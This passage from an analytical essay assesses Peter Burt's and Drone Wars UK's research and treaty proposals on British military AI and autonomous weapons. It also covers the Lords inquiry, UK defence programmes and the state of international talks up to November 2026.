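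Drone Wars UK later accepted part of this criticism. In *XLUUVs, Swarms, and STARTLE* (2020), an unsigned update to the report, it acknowledged that none of the projects it described was meant to produce an autonomous weapon directly. It added that many of the systems could be armed and freed from human control "with relatively little difficulty". That claim is hard to reconcile with Burt's finding of "significant obstacles" to making target recognition reliable.

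His central argument still holds because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. If the technology develops one function at a time, a government can sincerely say it has no plans for autonomous weapons and still leave its successors able to build them quickly. The documents he collected support this more modest claim, as well as his proposal that the government publish an annual list of the military research on AI and autonomy it funds.

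### Companies and universities

Drone Wars UK followed up the report with a survey of technology companies and a briefing on military AI, but it is not clear how much of either was Burt's work. *The iWars Survey* (2021), which has no named author, is a spreadsheet of 70 British technology companies and 100 from the United States and other allied countries. It marks each company red if military work is a substantial part of its business, amber if it does a limited amount and green if it has no known military work.

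Nearly all the arms manufacturers in the survey were working on automation or AI, and most of the large technology companies, though not Apple, were willing to take military contracts. Drone Wars UK found many of the companies through daily military news briefings, so the list probably over-represents those that already sold to armed forces. The colours cover all military business, so a red entry does not mean that a company makes autonomous weapons.

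The published summary of *None too clever?*, a December 2021 briefing from Drone Wars UK, does not name an author either. In *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, a 2023 submission to a House of Lords inquiry, Burt listed a review of military AI among "our recent work", which could mean the whole organisation's work. His signed 2024 blog post, *Neither Artificial Nor Intelligent*, is a better clue because its opening closely matches the wording of the briefing. He may well have written both, but he could also have reused a colleague's text.

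The briefing has a wider scope than *Off the Leash*, including cyber operations, electronic warfare and software that advises commanders. It also adds strategic risks to the technical ones. Leaders might go to war more readily if they could send machines, and rival powers might race to acquire the same systems. An AI system that could predict where an enemy would deploy its forces might also upset the balance between nuclear powers or other rivals. Drone Wars UK concluded that people must supervise military AI at all times, and criticised the MoD for pressing ahead before it had published any ethical principles.

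UNA-UK (2022), the British branch of a movement that supports the United Nations, studied 13 British universities' links to research relevant to autonomous weapons. Unlike Burt's survey, it also listed companies that academics had set up to sell their research. Many of these companies still shared staff or projects with the universities. Burt's part in this study is unclear, so its findings cannot be credited to him.

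### British programmes in 2026

Military drones and AI now receive far more money than they did when Burt wrote *Off the Leash*. Writing for Drone Wars UK in September 2026, Chris Cole summarised the government's new Defence Investment Plan. Over four years, the plan provides £5 billion for drones, more than £5 billion for AI and £1.8 billion for a "digital targeting web". It also commits the Army, at every level from corps to platoon, to "recce-strike", which means finding and attacking targets with the help of autonomous systems.

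The "digital targeting web" is a network meant to connect satellites, aircraft, drones and other sources of information with commanders and weapons. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a description in which AI would manage the data and help to rank targets and assign weapons to them, under human supervision. Burt had anticipated part of this in 2018, when he wrote that automated intelligence analysis was as important as autonomy in the weapons themselves. His building blocks describe the network less well, because they are the functions of a single drone, and much of the work of choosing targets would happen outside the drone. Even if a person approved every attack, they might depend on software to decide which targets to consider.

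The RAF is also developing drones to accompany piloted aircraft and carry out tasks such as surveillance and electronic warfare. Drone Wars UK's *An Overview of British Drone and Drone Development Programmes* describes the strategy the RAF published for these "autonomous collaborative platforms" in June 2024. Cole has reported for Drone Wars UK that the government had funded some of the smaller types but had postponed a decision on the largest, which could be a new British armed drone or a foreign design. In 2018, Burt knew of no working example of people and drones operating as a team.

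Swarms have developed more slowly. In 2020, Drone Wars UK reported that the RAF had set up a squadron to develop them, but the group's *Index* of publications lists a July 2022 article that found "little substance" to the squadron. More recently, the UK government announced a trial in which one operator controlled three uncrewed air and land vehicles that detected and classified threats. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes a larger experiment with American and Australian troops, where an important task was getting different machines to "speak the same language". RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* argues that swarms are worth pursuing even though neither side in Ukraine has made real use of them on the battlefield.

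Burt was broadly right that the armed forces would add autonomy gradually and keep people in a supervisory role. He was less accurate in expecting early military uses to be in low-risk work such as logistics. By 2026, finding and attacking targets had become central to the government's plans.

He also expected the first autonomous weapons to be drones, but a missile may have been first. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, the air power analyst Justin Bronk called the British-supplied Brimstone missile the closest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the war up to that point. An operator assigns it an area, where it can find and destroy vehicles on its own. Brimstone was already in service with the RAF in 2018, and Burt covered it in one row of an appendix.

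## What rules does he want for autonomous weapons, and how strong is his case?

Burt wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest, and he wants Britain to help negotiate it. His fullest signed statement is the evidence he sent in April 2023 to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. He wrote it for Drone Wars UK, a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so it gives the organisation's position as well as his own. He makes a good case that a person can be in charge of a weapon without really controlling it, but he offers much less on how anyone would enforce a treaty.

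### Which weapons count as autonomous?

*Off the Leash* used the Red Cross definition, but in 2023 Burt adopted a broader approach from Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons. This approach covers any technology that applies armed force based on a computer's processing of sensor data.

Burt and the Red Cross differ most over weapons whose operators approve each shot. The Red Cross definition leaves these out because it covers only weapons that attack without human intervention. Burt included them because the operator may depend entirely on what the computer reports.

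| Weapon | Red Cross definition | Article 36 approach, as Burt described it | Likely result under Burt's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone whose pilot finds the target and fires | Not covered | Probably not covered | No new rule |
| Air defence system whose operator approves each launch | Not covered | Covered | Regulation |
| Air defence system that fires automatically | Covered | Covered | Regulation, or a ban if nobody can control it |
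| Missile that searches an area for vehicles | Covered | Covered | Regulation, or a ban if nobody can control it |
| Sentry robot that fires at people on its own | Covered | Covered | Ban |

Taken literally, the broader wording also includes heat-seeking missiles, which air forces have used since the 1950s. This breadth is less of a problem if most of the weapons it covers face only light rules, but governments would still have to examine much of their existing arsenals before signing. Burt accepted that negotiators would have to settle the final definition.

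### What would he ban?

Burt would ban weapons that target people and weapons that people cannot effectively control. He considers a weapon uncontrollable if nobody can explain how it works, if it can set its own goals, or if it is too fast and complex for a person to control. He would also ban weapons that rely on machine learning to build their target profiles (the descriptions they compare with sensor data) and weapons whose profiles can change without human approval.

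He would legally require states, manufacturers and commanders to keep other autonomous weapons under meaningful human control. An operator would have to oversee the weapon, understand how it functions and be aware of the consequences of using it in the given situation.

The rule on machine learning would have the widest effect. Engineers commonly use machine learning to recognise vehicles in video, so the rule could prohibit a drone that attacked only tanks, even if it rarely made mistakes in tests. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes AI-guided drones in Ukraine that can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian forces jam them. Ukraine would have to give up a way to counter jamming during an invasion, and Burt did not discuss what it would get in return.

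He is also inconsistent about air defence systems. He would only regulate them, yet they are his main example of weapons too fast and complex for meaningful human control, which is one of his grounds for a ban. He could have argued that they deserve an exception because they mostly shoot at missiles and aircraft and can save lives, but he did not.

### Should a machine decide to kill?

Burt's basic objection is moral. A machine has no conscience or compassion and cannot take responsibility for what it does, so he thinks anyone who lets its calculations determine who dies is treating human beings as objects. He concluded that people must make such decisions "always as a matter of principle".

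This objection would still apply if machines became more accurate than soldiers, but Burt would then have to justify forbidding a weapon that would kill fewer civilians. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US government argued in a November 2026 paper that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. Burt's principle implies that a weapon that did so would still be wrong, which people who judge weapons mainly by their results will not accept.

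In an annex to *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement on military AI, the Ministry of Defence rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The UK Stop Killer Robots campaign, in *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, called this significant because the government had recognised a line that machines should not cross, but complained that the position lacked detail. The government says a commander remains responsible for every attack. It disagrees with Burt over how much a person has to do.

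### Can a person supervise a fast weapon?

Burt argued that supervision can become a formality. His main evidence was *Meaning-less human control*, a 2021 study by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts that Drone Wars UK published with the Centre for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems from around the world and analysed five well-known failures. They blamed the speed of the systems, the complexity of their tasks and the demands they place on operators. As computers took over more of the work, operators went from controlling the weapons to supervising them. Operators often had too little time, and understood too little of the situation or the computer's reasoning, to question its output.

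In one of the failures, near Tehran in January 2020, an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. According to Iranian investigators, the crew had moved their launcher without realigning it, so the airliner appeared to come from a different direction. The operator took it for a threat and fired without the required approval. The time pressure fits Bode and Watts's explanation, but people made the crucial mistakes. The loss of the RAF Tornado in 2003 is a better example because the computer made the error and the operator accepted it.

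The catalogue is good evidence of how operators' work has changed. Bode and Watts chose prominent disasters, so the failures cannot show how often supervision breaks down. They concluded that automation had made human control increasingly meaningless "under some conditions", but Burt left out that qualification when he summarised their findings for the Lords.

Later events have strengthened his argument, particularly about software that recommends targets to people. In a September 2024 blog post for *Peace News*, Burt wrote that military AI was being tested in Gaza and Ukraine. He said soldiers there were using it to sift huge volumes of data quickly, "with deadly results".

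On 28 February 2026 an American missile strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. According to a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with officials and summarised by Drone Wars UK, American staff had reassessed more than 1,000 potential targets within days, using the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and suggests targets. Some relied on the system too heavily and expected it to flag out-of-date information. A wall had separated the school from a neighbouring naval site for at least nine years. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by September, so it is uncertain how much the software contributed. But people were responsible for approving the targets, and they did not prevent the strike.

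The treaty Burt proposed in 2023 would not clearly cover a system like Maven, which does not fire weapons itself. Negotiators would need a separate rule on how armed forces choose targets.

The Ministry of Defence's best reply is that no single level of human supervision suits every weapon. Its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) says the right level depends on the system, the mission and the circumstances. This is reasonable, because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while officers planning to bomb a building usually have longer. But outsiders cannot tell from the ministry's phrase "context-appropriate" when there is too little human involvement, and Drone Wars UK has called the policy "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

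By June 2026 some officials wanted to make human involvement optional, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted in *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026). Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but suggested there might be exceptions. Policy had not changed, but the debate supports Burt's demand for a clearer rule, because the existing wording might allow a large change in practice.

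### Is existing law enough?

The British government maintains that international humanitarian law is adequate. That law applies to every weapon, so a commander who uses an autonomous weapon must still distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. The US government takes the same view. It also argues, Edwards reported, that states could adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly than a treaty, which would create a separate set of laws for the countries that ratified it.

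Burt replied that autonomous weapons would create situations the drafters of existing law never imagined. He also argued that powerful states deliberately stretch the law. He quoted Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law division, who said in 2009, "If you do something for long enough, the world will accept it." Burt's example was the use of drones to kill selected people away from battlefields. He expected states to win acceptance for autonomous weapons in the same way. He wanted a treaty to clarify the law and make it a war crime to use a weapon outside human control.

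But a government willing to stretch existing law could also stretch a new treaty, or refuse to join it. Burt could answer that a specific prohibition leaves less room for argument than a general standard such as proportionality. That answer supports his proposed ban on weapons that target people, since it is usually fairly clear what a weapon is designed to attack. It gives less support to his call for "meaningful human control", which lawyers could interpret almost as freely as "context-appropriate human involvement".

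### Would rivals go ahead anyway?

Ben Wallace, then Defence Secretary, wrote in his foreword to the AI strategy that Britain must not cede its adversaries "a vital advantage". Burt answered that this reasoning can justify any new weapon. He thought the government had not seriously considered alternatives, such as reducing international tensions or agreeing controls with other countries. He also rejected its claim to know that adversaries would use AI unethically, because little information was available about Russian or Chinese military doctrine on AI.

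He is right that the argument is too general, but it could still be correct about a particular weapon. The Ministry of Defence expected AI to shorten decision times so much that armed forces would often have to respond "at machine speed". If so, a country that insisted on human approval might lose to one that did not. Semafor quoted a British defence official as saying that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

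A treaty would remove this worry only if each side could trust the others to obey it, and Burt did not explain how anyone would check. His own account of the technology makes checking look difficult. He told the Lords that a technical upgrade could allow some existing weapons to operate without human approval, so an inspector who examined one before the upgrade might find nothing wrong.

Drone Wars UK's *Fine words, Few assurances* (2022), an unsigned critique of the MoD's AI policy, points out that governments control nuclear, biological and chemical technology without stifling research. But inspectors can look for nuclear material or a chemical plant much more easily than for a change in software. The closest precedent may be the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspection system. Most countries appear to respect it, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years.

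### Criticism of the Defence AI Strategy

Burt thought the MoD had put safety second. He pointed to its aim to "enable – rather than constrain" the adoption of AI, and to its habit of qualifying ethical commitments so that they would not slow development. Drone Wars UK had made the same criticism in 2022, partly in the same words, and suggested that the MoD would use its ethical principles as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, also questioned the emphasis on speed and asked how the MoD would develop new ways to check that AI systems were reliable.

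The strategy does contain one firm limit, which Burt did not mention. The MoD promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control "at all times". Its vagueness about other weapons is harder to excuse when it could be so definite about nuclear ones.

He also objected to the MoD's plan to keep the risks of AI "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard principle in British safety law. The principle requires an organisation to keep reducing a risk until the money, time or trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Burt wanted a more precautionary standard for high-risk military AI, which regulators could relax as they gained confidence in the technology.

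His concern is reasonable, because nobody can properly judge whether a precaution is worthwhile without a fair idea of the risk, and new AI systems have little safety record. But he did not say what the stricter standard would require or what evidence would justify relaxing it. Britain's civil nuclear regulator, whose powers he had wanted to extend, applies the same principle, so the regulator's independence and legal powers may matter more than the wording of the standard.

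Burt's 2023 claim that AI was too fragile and error-prone for safety-critical uses such as driverless cars has dated badly. Waymo, Google's sister company, was already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix without a driver. It has since expanded to other American cities and reported fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. This does not show that autonomous weapons would be reliable, because Waymo's cars work in places the company has mapped in detail, while weapons have to deal with enemies trying to deceive them. But Burt cannot use the errors of current systems to justify a permanent ban.

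The Ministry of Defence (MoD) has since issued a directive on AI safety, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. Other changes look more like what Burt feared. In 2026 Drone Wars UK reported that the MoD had replaced its AI ethics panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group" and had exempted a £100 million AI taskforce from some financial and procedural controls. Concern about safeguards extends beyond peace campaigners. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, by Georgia Cole and Isabella Wilkinson (2026), appeared on a website for national security specialists.

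### His proposals for Britain

Burt asked Parliament to pass an AI Act that would ban the most harmful uses and make no exception for the armed forces. He cited the European Union's planned AI law as an example, although that law excludes military systems. He also wanted an independent AI regulator with power over the MoD, for much the same reasons he had wanted outside regulation of nuclear safety. He wrote that the MoD's internal regulators were less independent and transparent than civilian ones and worked to lower standards.

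His other proposals were a public commitment to meaningful human control and a binding treaty, tighter controls on exports of military and dual-use technology, and a "digital Hippocratic oath" for computer scientists. The export controls would include a ban on arms sales to governments with poor human rights records. He predicted that the government would not like any of these proposals.

The regulator is the best of these ideas. Britain could create one without waiting for other countries, and it could inspect software that the MoD would never show to a foreign government. It would need security-cleared staff and the power to stop a project. The oath would probably achieve the least, because it would not bind the companies and officials who decide what engineers build.

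### What the Lords and the government decided

In December 2023 the Lords committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, which asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a weapon's life, and keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. It also called for swift agreement on an effective international instrument, a looser demand than the binding treaty Burt wants. Other campaigners and academics had asked for some of the same things, so the overlap with Burt's proposals does not show that his evidence influenced the committee.

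The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, published in February 2024, pointed to the government's 2022 policy documents and its discussions with technologists, ethicists, lawyers and civil society groups. It added that adapting to new technology was "not a new challenge for Defence". Despite the committee's support for clearer rules, the government declined to adopt an official definition and maintained that existing law was sufficient. These were the two points that mattered most to Burt's case.

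### Treaty talks since 2023

In his evidence, Burt counted 87 states in favour of a binding agreement, 11 against and 36 undecided. He called the 87 "a majority of nations", but they were a majority only of the 134 states he counted, not of the 193 members of the United Nations. He cited the support of China and Iran as evidence that adversaries might accept limits. China is a doubtful example, because it would ban only weapons that cannot be switched off. The headline of his June 2023 article in *Peace News* gave the number of opponents as ten, including Britain.

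By September 2026 the number in favour had risen to 130, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots runs this tracker, which Burt had used. The 130 are a clear majority of UN members. The tracker also counted 76 states that were ready to negotiate from a text drafted by a UN group of experts.

The number of opponents has hardly changed. Edwards quoted the director of Stop Killer Robots, who put it at about a dozen, including the United States, Russia and Israel. These few countries can block an agreement because the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. Before the members met in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries proposed opening negotiations on rules to limit killing by machines without human control. The United States wanted five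 more years of work on a non-binding document.

The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Burt had warned in 2023 that there was "only a limited amount of time" to act, and had predicted that powerful states would obstruct a treaty.

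Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as other governments did to ban landmines and cluster bombs. No single country could then block a treaty, which might make the weapons less acceptable even to governments that refused to sign. But it would not bind the United States or Russia, so it would leave the MoD's argument about rivals largely unanswered.
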